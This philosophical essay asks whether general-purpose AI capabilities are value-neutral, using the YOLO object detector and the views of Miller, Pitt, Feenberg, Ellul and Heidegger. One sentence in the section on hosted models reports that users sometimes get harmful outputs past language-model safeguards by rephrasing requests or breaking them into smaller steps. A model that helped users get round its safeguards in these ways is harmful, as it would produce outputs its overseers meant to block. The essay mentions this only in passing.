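# Are general-purpose AI capabilities value-neutral or value-laden in their design?

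## What it means to call an AI capability neutral

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technological artefacts carry no values, so that only their uses can be good or bad. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* gives the example of a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for a starving one. On this view, neither use makes the knife itself good or bad. Opponents hold that some artefacts are value-laden, meaning that they carry or favour certain values because of how people made them, whatever a particular user wants. Philosophers have mostly debated this using hammers, guns and bridges as examples.

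Companies and universities build artificial intelligence (AI) models whose abilities, such as detecting objects in a picture or writing text, serve many tasks that the builders never singled out. Such an ability is a general-purpose capability. It looks like a good candidate for neutrality because its builders seem to have had no particular use in mind. But it also results from many decisions about data, training and release, any of which might favour some values over others.

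### How developers make and release a general model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of general-purpose AI into stages. The stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. Developers first collect and filter training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the first large training run, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and it produces a base model with broad abilities and no fixed task.

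Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it declines to do. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. They then combine the model with other software to make a system that people can use. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

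A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and offer the model as a hosted service over the internet, or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can recall open weights, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. Either way, much of the adaptation happens after release. A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a model in a product or operation, may train it a little more, connect it to a database or build it into its own product. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers do it, and their decisions carry over into many products.

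The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however it reaches the market, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording.

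The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no measure of generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough one. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission gives language the most weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. But a model that meets these criteria is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose without meeting them. The guidelines are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

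An object detector almost certainly falls outside this legal category, since it generates no language and performs only one task. The *International AI Safety Report* is more inclusive of specialised models. It counts programs that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The legal boundary matters little to the dispute about neutrality, because language models and object detectors both have a general-purpose capability. A language model is general because it performs many tasks, while a detector's single task is general in that it serves people with very different aims.

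### What an object detector does

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of object detectors that began with Joseph Redmon, a computer vision researcher at the University of Washington. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version. The network divides an image into grids at three scales and predicts three boxes for each cell. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one "objectness" score for whether it contains an object, and 80 for the object's possible labels. The labels come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people marked 80 kinds of everyday things, including people, cars and zebras.

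From such numbers the program works out how confident to be in each box. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula for the original YOLO:

confidence = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

P(object) is the probability that the box contains an object, and P(class | object) is the probability that the object, if there is one, belongs to a given class, for example zebra. IoU ("intersection over union") measures how well the box fits. It is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Outside training there is no true box, so the network has to estimate the fit. A high score requires both a likely object and a well-placed box.

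The program then drops every box whose score is below a threshold, and removes duplicates. Whoever runs the detector can choose the threshold. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), another textbook, includes a demonstration that uses an off-the-shelf detector with a few lines of code and no further training. Lowering the threshold reveals more guesses, including a "couch" and a "bed" that each cover most of the picture, with scores of around 0.54.

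An object detector gives its user a list of boxes, labels and scores, and everything after that depends on what a deployer adds. *Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026) relies on a standard method called tracking by detection, which finds the objects in each frame of a video and then follows them from frame to frame. The same method would work for following one person across a crowded station. In a car, a box around a pedestrian can trigger the brakes, while other systems can use the centre of a box to aim a camera or a gun. The published description of a talk by Redmon (2018), *Computers can see. Now what?*, mentions self-driving vehicles and cancer screening as uses for YOLO, and then the military's interest in computer vision for drone warfare. The newsletter Import AI (2018) concluded that systems like YOLO are so broadly useful that bad actors will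 use them as well.

### Three questions about the detector

People who disagree about whether such a detector is neutral may be answering different questions:

- Does the detector itself carry a value?
- Does it make some uses likelier than others?
- Can its developer control which uses occur?

The neutrality thesis concerns whether an artefact carries a value. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) sets out a strong form, which holds that technological artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute it. But a critic who rejects the thesis because of, say, a city bench with spikes to keep homeless people off could still think that YOLO, an object detector, is neutral. A gun sight that contains the detector is a different artefact, and its makers did choose a particular use, so someone can call the model neutral and the sight value-laden without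 contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes the position that technology is value-laden to the extent that it enables or even invites some actions and inhibits others. A defender of the neutrality thesis can accept that technology affects what people do in this way but deny that this makes it value-laden. For example, the object-detection model YOLOv3 can process a small image in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video. If it took a minute per image, hardly anyone would use it to watch a crowd. The defender can grant that the model's speed makes such watching more likely and still insist that any wrong lies with the people who watch.

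Designers can also build a value into a capability without much changing how people use it. Suppose a developer who cares about privacy publishes the code for an object detector with an added step that deletes every box labeled "person". If a thing's values lie in what its designers built it to do, this detector carries the value of privacy. Yet any competent programmer could remove the step in a minute, so it would barely change what people do with the detector.

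Some versions of the neutrality thesis conflate these questions. One, from an essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, is that a new technology can have bad consequences only if its users have morally condemnable preferences or if decent users act out of ignorance. That is partly a prediction, and it could fail in the case of the detector. Shops, stations and employers might each install person-tracking for a defensible reason, knowing that the others are doing the same, until nobody can cross the city unobserved. If that outcome is bad, it would count against the IEET version, because it came about without vicious preferences or much ignorance. It would still leave open whether the detector itself carries a value.

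Control is a separate issue, as Redmon's history shows. Redmon and Farhadi put all their code online. They closed the YOLOv3 paper by asking how people would use these detectors. They hoped for zebra counts in national parks, and worried about the harvesting of personal information and about the military. In a footnote, they disclosed funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research, citing "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). By quitting, he withheld his future work from the people he was worried about, but he could not take back the detector. Six years later the feral horse researchers were using YOLO11, a later member of the family.

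A company that offered the same detector only as a hosted service could turn a customer away or close an account, even if the weights were identical to a set that anyone can download. Control therefore depends heavily on how a model is released, and a difference in control cannot by itself show that only one of the copies carries a value. So a company can consistently believe its model is neutral and still refuse to sell it to an army. Hosting does not give the company complete control, however. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users of today's language models can still sometimes get harmful outputs past the safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

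Timing also limits control. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the "dilemma of control", which dates to a 1980 work by Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people can still steer it but cannot predict its effects well. By the time they know the effects, society depends on the technology and investors have a stake in it. Early prediction is probably even harder for a general-purpose capability, since there are more uses to foresee.

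### Accuracy, speed and even-handedness

"Value" has so far meant moral value. Heyndels gives autonomy, fairness and loyalty as examples of values, and notes that there are also non-moral values, such as aesthetic and prudential ones. Engineers also pursue what the *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls instrumental values, such as reliability and cost. A detector's accuracy and speed belong with these, as performance values. The neutrality thesis is about moral values, so Redmon and Farhadi's desire for a fast detector does not by itself refute it.

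Performance values still involve choices. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A general detector has no single purpose, so researchers use a benchmark as a substitute for one. The usual score for detectors is average precision, which rewards finding the objects in each class without raising many false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough, and someone has to choose the threshold. An older convention required an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. The COCO benchmark averages the score over increasingly strict thresholds, up to 0.95. The rival detector DSSD513 narrowly beat YOLOv3 on the COCO measure, 33.2 to 33.0, but YOLOv3 won easily on the older one, 57.9 to 53.3.

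Redmon and Farhadi objected that COCO's emphasis on tight boxes must reduce its emphasis on correct labels, and that people notice a wrong label much more readily than a slightly shifted box. They also admitted that they had been looking for a way to make their results look good, but the objection holds regardless. Which detector is better depends on what its users care about, and COCO's designers chose what to reward before any particular user was involved.

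A detector's performance score can take on moral weight once the detector is in use. YOLOv3 scored 41.9 on large objects and only 18.3 on small ones. Missing a few distant animals makes a zebra count a little low, but a car that misses a distant pedestrian could cause a death. Similarly, a low detection threshold brings false alarms, which are a nuisance in a wildlife survey and may be fatal in a weapon. Defenders of neutrality can claim this as support, because the moral weight seems to come from the use. Critics can reply that a developer who expects the detector to end up in cars, and still optimises for something other than small objects, has already made a decision about other people's safety. Much of the disagreement is over how far that decision is part of the model itself, rather than only the developer's responsibility.

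"Neutral" has one more meaning, which has become common with chatbots. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down controversies about their own creators, uses "neutrality" for whether a technology serves the goals of its users or those of its manufacturer. It also quotes the developer xAI's stated aim of making its chatbot Grok "politically neutral". Both uses concern what a chatbot says and whose side it takes. A perfectly impartial chatbot could still be value-laden, since a developer that trains a model to treat political opponents even-handedly is trying to build in fairness, which is a moral value. A detector that puts a box around a protester expresses no political opinion, but it may or may not be neutral in the sense used in the neutrality thesis.

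## Instrumental, substantive and critical theories of technology

An older debate concerns technology as a whole rather than single artefacts. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg divided its participants into two camps. Instrumentalists regard technology as a set of neutral means to ends that people choose elsewhere, for instance in politics or religion. Substantivists regard it as a cultural force that reshapes society whatever people intend to use it for. Feenberg rejected both views and argued for a "critical theory of technology", which holds that people build values into technology and could build in different ones.

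### Four senses of neutrality

Instrumentalism is the common-sense view, and Feenberg considers it the dominant one among modern governments. He distinguishes four things that people usually mean when they call technology neutral:

- It is indifferent to ends. Nothing ties a tool to any one of the purposes that people can use it for.
- It is indifferent to political systems. A hammer or a steam turbine is useful under capitalism and socialism alike. Laws and religious institutions do not transfer so easily, because they depend on so much else in the society they come from.
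- It is rational in a way that holds everywhere. Technology rests on claims about cause and effect that anyone can verify, so what works in one society should work in another.
- It answers to a single standard of efficiency. People can compare machines in any country or period by how much they raise the productivity of labour.

YOLO seems neutral in all four senses. The same weights can help someone count zebras or watch a crowd, and they produce the same bounding boxes in a democracy and a dictatorship. The overlap between two boxes is a geometric measurement, and laboratories everywhere can compare detectors by their average precision.

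Only indifference to ends comes close to the neutrality thesis. Someone could believe that a detector carries no values and still think average precision is a bad way to judge detectors in cars. Joseph Pitt, a later defender of neutrality, argues about whether artefacts hold values, and he could give up the single standard of efficiency without abandoning his position.

Together, the four senses encourage the view that, because technology is neutral and efficient, it is rational to use it without reservation, apart from a few exceptions. People who hold life sacred, for example, may refuse to use reproductive technologies even if they think the techniques are neutral. But every such refusal reduces efficiency. Feenberg gives the instrumentalists' fundamental law as "You cannot optimize two variables". On this view, values can limit technology but cannot change what counts as good technology,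 so a developer who deletes every box labelled "person" to protect privacy has made a worse detector.

### Effects that nobody chose

Feenberg uses fast food to show what instrumentalists miss. An instrumentalist could say that it provides a nourishing meal without needless social complications. Feenberg replies that this treats eating as just taking in calories. The family dinner also reaffirmed the family's unity every evening, and nothing comparable has replaced it. A family that wanted only a quicker meal also ended up with a different family life. This is a substantive effect, meaning a change in how people live that comes with a technology regardless of what they wanted from it.

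The evidence in this case is thin. Feenberg concedes that nobody claims fast food "causes" the decline of the traditional family, and relies on a correlation that he calls significant. The causation could partly run the other way, since parents who work late may buy fast food because family dinners have already become difficult. An instrumentalist could also say that the evening ritual is another end, which the family failed to weigh properly. That reply is weaker where no single decision produces the effect, as in the city where many separate person-trackers add up to constant observation, an outcome that nobody weighed.

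### Ellul on autonomous technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul goes much further in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). His subject is "technique". *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a study of Ellul's sociology, defines it as the whole range of standardised, rational procedures for reaching goals. It includes machines, bureaucracies and the habit of thinking in terms of means and goals. A police filing system and a benchmark for object detectors are both techniques in this sense.

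Ellul asserts, in a phrase Feenberg quotes, that technique "has become autonomous". He means that each technique makes the next one necessary, so politics and morality no longer decide the course of development. In his account of industrialisation, nobody chose the society that resulted. Machines produced more goods than the old markets could absorb, so distribution had to be organised too. Organised production required disciplined labour, and tired workers needed mass amusement. Only a strong state could coordinate all this, and it needed propaganda to win people's consent.

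Ellul rejects the view that only the use of a technology can be bad. A man can use his car to take a trip or to kill his neighbours, but Ellul calls the killing a crime, not a use. He sees a technique as the one best way of doing something, so people can only follow its rules or do without it. He concludes that "there is no difference at all between technique and its use." This argument fails for a general-purpose capability. A biologist counting zebras and a policeman following a suspect can run the same detector, with the same threshold, as its documentation recommends. Both follow the technical rules, but they use the detector for different purposes.

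Ellul's argument about the police fits detectors better. Everyone is pleased when the police get better at catching criminals, he says, but to be sure of catching them, the police have to supervise everybody. The apparatus therefore spreads to the whole population without any perverse decision by a government. He cites the "suspect files" that the Paris prefect of police described in 1951, which recorded anyone the police had ever suspected, even if no legal proceedings had followed. Similarly, a camera system that looks for one person in a station must first detect all the other people there. Still, somebody decides whether to store the detections of those other people or delete them at once, and Ellul gives no good reason to think that this decision must always be the same.

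He does claim that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available. His main example is the atomic bomb, which he regards as an unavoidable stage on the way to nuclear power because the bomb was easier to engineer. Yet he also calls the state's action "the deciding factor" in atomic research, and says that the state would not have spent so much without a war. Without that spending, he adds, all atomic research would have halted, including peaceful research. On this account, a government could have stopped the bomb, though only by stopping peaceful research too. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that politics does not condition technical progress.

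### Heidegger on standing reserve

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave substantivism its other classic form. Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* summarises Heidegger's claim that modern technology turns the whole world, people included, into "standing reserve", meaning raw material for technical processes. Heidegger contrasts a Greek craftsman, who makes a chalice by bringing out something already in the materials, with the builders of a modern dam on the Rhine, who make the river fit their plan. He calls this way of seeing things only as resources "enframing".

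Heidegger thought the danger was that people would lose the ability to understand even themselves in any other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw the grip of technology as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries, rather than a result of machines. According to the same entry, he denied that he was doing philosophy of technology.

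Feenberg's main objection to Heidegger is that his argument is too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg's essay from the early 1990s, quotes a 1949 lecture in which Heidegger called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A similar objection applies to treating a detector as an illustration of standing reserve because it reduces a crowd to a list of boxes and scores. A car's computer has to reduce a pedestrian to a box in order to brake for her, and it is designed to do this because she matters. Heidegger's argument also doesn't help an engineer choose between two designs for a detector.

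### "Take it or leave it"

Feenberg argues that instrumentalists and substantivists share a "take it or leave it" attitude to technology. For instrumentalists, tools are neutral, so their design is not a political question and people can argue only about how widely to use them. For substantivists, technology carries a culture of domination, so people can only go along with it or retreat to a simpler life. In both cases, critics can at most draw a boundary around technology. The philosopher Albert Borgmann, for example, wanted a growing craft sector beside the automated economy, which he would have left much as it was. Feenberg doubts that people could agree on where such boundaries should lie. He also thinks that efficiency would usually prevail in disputes over them, because it is the only value that everyone in a modern society still shares.

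Feenberg supports the claim that technology is not neutral with two attempts to use Western technology in the service of other values. Japan began importing it in the late 19th century to preserve its independence and traditions, and the Soviet Union imported it to build communism. He thinks both ended up with much the same industrial civilisation as the West. An instrumentalist can say this happened because ordinary people preferred prosperity to tradition or ideology. Feenberg answers that a neutral technology should be able to serve many ends, and in these cases it seems to have served only one.

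Two countries are a small sample, and Feenberg later said that how distinctive Japan remains is disputed. The Soviet case also has a simpler explanation, which Feenberg gives in *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement of his position. Soviet planners copied Western machines and management methods together, and capitalist firms had developed both to control workers from above. If this is right, the convergence is evidence about the technology the planners copied, not about technology in general.

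### The case for redesign

Feenberg's alternative depends on refuting technological determinism. He splits it into the thesis that technical progress follows a single fixed track and the thesis that society has to adapt to whatever technology requires, and he answers each with a historical case.

He argues against the idea of a single track with the example of the early bicycle, following the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Sportsmen rode machines with a high front wheel, which were fast but unstable, while people who wanted transport preferred two wheels of equal size. The two designs competed for years before the "safety" design won. It benefited from every later improvement, so the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early stage of the modern bicycle. The example shows that there was more than one path at the outset, but not that the high-wheeler would have lasted, since most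 people in any society would probably prefer the safer design.

The case against the second thesis is stronger. When the British Parliament debated factory hours in 1844, opponents of regulation said that a shorter working day for women and children would be "fatal" to manufacturing. Owners thought the machines required child workers, but the machines had been built for children. Once the law removed children from the factories, the predicted catastrophe did not happen. Children went to school and started work later, with more skill and discipline, and engineers began to design machines for such workers. Feenberg gives no figures for what the change cost, but child labor was clearly not a technical necessity.

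His concept of the "technical code" is meant to explain how such changes become part of technology. A technical code is the set of design standards through which social judgements, usually those of the dominant groups, enter the definition of a properly made object. Steamboat boilers are an example. American boilers often exploded, and in 1816 the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to make safer ones. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted regulation, pointing out that passengers kept travelling. Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852, by which time accidents had killed another 5,000 people. Thicker walls and safety valves then sharply reduced the accident rate. Today people regard thick walls as part of a properly made boiler rather than an added expense for safety.

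Feenberg uses the history of boiler regulation to challenge the idea that designing for other values always reduces efficiency. Engineers often find designs that meet several demands at once, and he later gives the example of the electric car, which suits both commuters and environmentalists. He is right that "efficient" means little until someone has settled what the object must do. But he overstates the case when he says that raising a standard involves no payment, because someone had to buy the thicker iron. The law made that cost routine by removing the cheaper option. A defender of the neutrality thesis could also accept the whole history and still say that safety was a value held by Congress and the passengers, not one contained in the boiler.

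### Neutral or value-laden, autonomous or controlled

In a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, arranged the positions in a grid, with determinism now in a box of its own:

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: means and ends are completely separate | Determinism, such as the theory that all societies modernise along the same lines | Instrumentalism, which goes with a liberal belief in progress |
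| Value-laden: the means bring a way of life, and its ends, with them | Substantivism | Critical theory |

The columns concern whether people can decide the next step in a technology's development, not whether a developer can control what customers do with a finished model. A company that has published the weights of a detector might have no control over how people use it, yet still be completely free to decide how to develop the next one.

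Determinists and substantivists agree that people do not control technology, but determinists are usually optimistic about this. They think technology serves universal needs, as the car extends our feet and the computer our brains. Substantivists think it brings its own conception of the good life. Feenberg explains the difference by asking whether technology is more like money, which can in principle serve any way of life, or more like a religion, which excludes the alternatives. Ellul only partly fits the substantivist category. He wrote that technique in itself is neither good nor bad, but that calling it neutral was no longer useful because it had become the judge of what is moral.

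The lecture also offers a useful reply to people who look for values inside a device and find only mechanism. Scientists can't discover what makes a 1,000-yen note money by studying the note, because that depends on how people treat it. If values belong to technology in a similar way, an engineer could inspect every weight in a detector and find no value there without showing that the detector is neutral. But the analogy also raises a problem for Feenberg. A banknote has its value only within a society that accepts it, so a detector's values might likewise change when it moves from a nature reserve to a police force, which is close to what instrumentalists have always said.

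Feenberg compares efficiency to a picture frame. Every picture in a museum has a frame, but the frame does not determine what is in the picture. Similarly, every technology has to be efficient at something, but weapons and medicines can both be efficient. This is his answer to both Heidegger and the instrumentalists, and it seems correct. It shows that people can choose between technologies with different effects, but it does not show that a better version of any particular technology, such as object detection, is possible.

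### Was Heidegger a fatalist?

The philosopher Iain Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, argues that Feenberg makes Heidegger too easy to dismiss. Thomson is responding to Feenberg's later book, *Questioning Technology* (1999), which accuses Heidegger of treating technology as having a fixed essence and therefore a fixed future. According to Thomson, Heidegger used "essence" almost as a verb, for the way things show up to people in a given period. Enframing is our "destiny" in the sense that our history has brought us to it, but we are not fated to remain in it. Heidegger hoped for a new beginning in which people would stop treating everything as a resource.

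Heidegger also advised using devices while remaining free to let go of them. Thomson's example is the Amish, who try out new devices, sometimes for years, before deciding whether they will strengthen the community or divide it. Some keep their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt life at home. Thomson admits that the advice needs refining, because nobody should have to be ready to give up a pacemaker.

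Thomson argues persuasively that Heidegger was not a simple fatalist. Feenberg defended the word "fatalistic" in 1991 by quoting Heidegger's remark that people can at most awaken a readiness to expect a god. That does sound like waiting, but hoping for change differs from thinking it impossible. The bigger weakness of Heidegger's advice is that he addresses it to users. Users can limit technology they own, as when an Amish family keeps its phone in the outhouse, but a commuter has no such control over a station's cameras. Thomson concludes that Heidegger's ideas probably leave no room for democratic control of technology, though he attributes this to Heidegger's low opinion of democracy rather than to fatalism.

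### What a developer should do

On the instrumentalist view, a developer should make the detector as fast and accurate as possible and let customers and legislators decide what it is used for. The developer may refuse an objectionable customer, but has no reason to think that the design itself needs moral attention. This advice is weakest when the developer can foresee a harm that no individual customer has a reason to prevent.

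Ellul thinks developers have almost no power to change the course of technology. Even the moral conversion of the technicians would make no difference, he writes; at best, "they would cease to be good technicians." Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision fits this view, since other people kept building versions of YOLO. But this is only one case, and Redmon's code was already public. A group that controlled a scarce and expensive model might achieve more by stopping work.

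Elwell applies Ellul's theory to recent technology and makes the more definite claim that large organisations developed facial recognition, internet tracking and similar systems to suit themselves and are best placed to exploit them. He expects general artificial intelligence to increase their power and control further. His argument is about half right for object detection. A few biologists can download a detector and use it to follow wild horses, but following a person across a city also requires cameras throughout the city, which publishing the detector's weights does not provide.

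Feenberg discusses computers more than either of the classic substantivists did. In 1991 he presented a choice between designing them to intensify control and designing them to expand communication. His favourite example is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company gave its subscribers for consulting databases. The company made it look like a telephone accessory to avoid frightening people with office equipment. This resemblance encouraged users to chat with strangers, often in search of companionship or sex. Skilled internet users similarly introduced email, which the internet's designers had not originally planned.

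Instrumentalists could cite both examples in their favour, since the users decided what the technology was for. Feenberg replies that what a device means to the groups that decide its fate also shapes its later versions. The Minitel's telephone styling had also helped to suggest the new use. The case therefore supports the modest conclusion that design made chatting more likely without anyone intending it. It is poor evidence that the designers' values prevailed, because the designers had wanted something else.

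The internet's later history fits Feenberg's theory better. He argues that once a few corporations controlled the main platforms, they introduced designs for harvesting personal data. He attributes this to "operational autonomy", managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Conscientious engineers therefore cannot solve the problem alone, because their employers set the criteria they work to. Feenberg wants the public to intervene through protests, boycotts, lawsuits and regulation, and experts to turn the resulting demands into specifications. Thomson, who is sympathetic, notes that egalitarian movements have found it very hard to hold large alliances together.

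Another difficulty is that, as Feenberg acknowledges, the public almost always intervenes after a technology's release. This was tolerable for boilers, because inspectors could find them and owners could replace them, but it is much less tolerable for open model weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

It is also unclear what a redesigned detector would be. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, and thicker walls helped in every steamboat, but no change to a general detector serves a goal everyone shares and helps in every use. Removing the label "person" would protect people in a crowd from being tracked, but it would make the detector useless for stopping a car in front of pedestrians. Value-sensitive design, which turns the values of affected people into design requirements, is one attempt to handle such conflicts. But the more uses a capability has, the more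 likely the best design for one group will be bad for another. More uses also make it easier to redesign the finished product instead, where someone knows whether the camera is on a car or in a station.

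## The argument that artefacts hold no values

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave an explicit argument that values belong to people and never to things such as boilers, in a 2014 essay whose title borrows the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, whose paper is largely a reply to Pitt, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An artefact can hold values in more than a trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
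2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either hold no values or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Someone who values safety, for example, endorses a world with fewer accidents and tries to bring it about. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, quote Pitt as saying that he has to show why artefacts cannot have values, rather than stipulate that they cannot.

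### The blueprint and the stadium

Pitt defends step 2 with the example of Robert Moses's bridges. According to a well-known story, Moses, a New York official, had low bridges built over Long Island's roads to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches. Pitt imagines a blueprint of one of these bridges and asks where on it the racism is. The blueprint gives the bridge's height, but it also gives many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to count one of them as a value and the rest as measurements. He doesn't find a value in the finished bridge either, only stone and pavement, and he asks what colour the value is and how much it weighs.

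Pitt thinks that even if artefacts could hold values, they would hold so many that it would be arbitrary to pick out one as the artefact's own. His example is the football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech. The president may value it for the prestige that a winning team brings, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as a symbol of everything good about the place. Other people may think a university should not have such a stadium at all. Designing anything also takes many decisions, each of which involves values. Costa and Andrade point out that this is the version of neutrality Pitt defends most seriously: artefacts may hold values in some sense, but so many that saying so tells us nothing significant.

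Pitt also worries that people who blame machines are excusing themselves. Nobody has to fire a gun, so the person who does cannot blame the gun. Miller replies that arms dealers also excuse themselves, by saying that they only supply neutral tools. He adds that technology does make people do things, as when a wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it. Costa and Andrade note that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it" as a defence, and that critics of guns usually mean only that guns make killing easier. Pitt's worry about how people talk is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether artefacts hold values.

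### Must a value be identifiable?

Miller's first objection to Pitt is that step 1 shifts from the question of what exists to the question of what people can know. A value could be present in an artefact even if nobody could detect it. Pitt is a pragmatist, so he might answer that an undetectable value would make no practical difference. Miller's counterexample is a bench with high bars between the seats. The bars stop homeless people from lying down, and they work so well partly because most passers-by never notice what they are for.

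Heyndels, who also rejects Pitt's conclusion, thinks this objection fails. The bench example shows that a value can be hard to notice, not that it can be impossible to identify. Similarly, a programmer could tell from the code of the social network X whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program could not. Heyndels is right about this. Miller shows that Pitt has given little support for step 1, but not that it is false.

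Miller's objection to Pitt's definition is more successful. Miller defines a value as any basis for ranking states of affairs by how desirable they are or how things ought to be. People can value the beauty of mathematics in this sense without any urge to do mathematics. And if a value is an endorsement that motivates action, only something with a mind can have one, so Pitt's conclusion follows from his definition alone. Heyndels notes that this objection damages step 2 rather than step 1, and offers a simpler correction, that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, and not the act of endorsing it. A bridge cannot endorse fairness, but it could still promote or obstruct it.

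### The Values-Principle

To answer the blueprint challenge, Miller needs a way to find values in things, and he doesn't want to rely on how an artefact feels to its user. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. But Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service and felt as if he were carrying "a heavy broomstick", while Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero.

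Miller's test, which he calls the Values-Principle, looks at physical features instead. An artefact embodies a value if it meets three conditions:

- It has a value-laden function.
- It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
- Those features have "no other reasonable justification".

Miller applies the test to the iPhone XS, which reportedly smoothed wrinkles and blemishes in selfies. He says the phone's processor would embody social and aesthetic values if some part of it had no use except to make selfies more attractive.

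The principle gives Pitt the distinction he asked for between the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. A roadbed has to bear the weight of traffic, whoever is travelling, whereas an unusually low bridge needs another explanation. That explanation is not on the blueprint, but Miller argues that empirical observation always relies on theory. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report that water drops behave oddly near charged plates. Miller's argument is a good answer to the blueprint challenge if what a feature is for counts as a fact about the artefact.

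Miller's reply about the stadium is weaker. He compares values with money, since a five-dollar bill is still a five-dollar bill even if a few people disagree. He adds that a university with no interest in football would have built a dozen dingy bleachers instead. The stadium's scale shows that Virginia Tech cared about football, but not whether the president's reasons or the players' matter more. Costa and Andrade give a better reply by separating an artefact's function from people's reasons for making or using it. A chair is for sitting on, even if someone throws it at an enemy. Likewise, the stadium is for football, whatever the president hopes to gain. However, this answers Pitt only by giving the stadium a function with no obvious moral value.

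### The bridges of Long Island

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) made the story about Moses famous. Winner wrote that Moses deliberately made some 200 bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses to pass under. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, would then have had trouble reaching the beaches. If that is true, Moses built racial discrimination into the bridges, where voters and courts were unlikely to notice it.

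Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which based it on two interviews, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman, speaking almost half a century after Moses built the bridges, recalled noticing how low they were and measuring one with his arm. Joerges counted 151 journal citations, by 1998, of Winner's article and the book that reprinted it, and he found that the details changed as authors passed the story on. In one German version, Moses became an architect and Winner discovered the low bridges himself. Winner's own accounts also differ. His original essay concerns the parkways, but his later preface to *The Whale and the Reactor* puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway.

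Joerges also asked American civil engineers why the bridges were so low. They gave him two ordinary reasons, quoted in the Washington Post's *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*: the parkways already excluded commercial traffic, and higher bridges would have cost much more. Joerges called Moses a "structural racist" but concluded that he did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners weren't doing. The French sociologist Bruno Latour (2022), citing the plans, agrees that Moses meant to keep trucks off the parkways, but dismisses the claim about Black bus passengers as the ideology of social critics.

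Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, two other sociologists, objected to the attempt to correct the record. They considered the story an urban legend whose truth nobody could ever settle. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had never claimed to know Moses's true intentions. He argued that social scientists should be careful with parables, and that Winner's theory was doubtful for any artefact, not just for these bridges. The evidence is thin, so it seems sensible to be unsure about Moses's motives. But Woolgar and Cooper go too far, because a written instruction from Moses to his engineers would be strong evidence.

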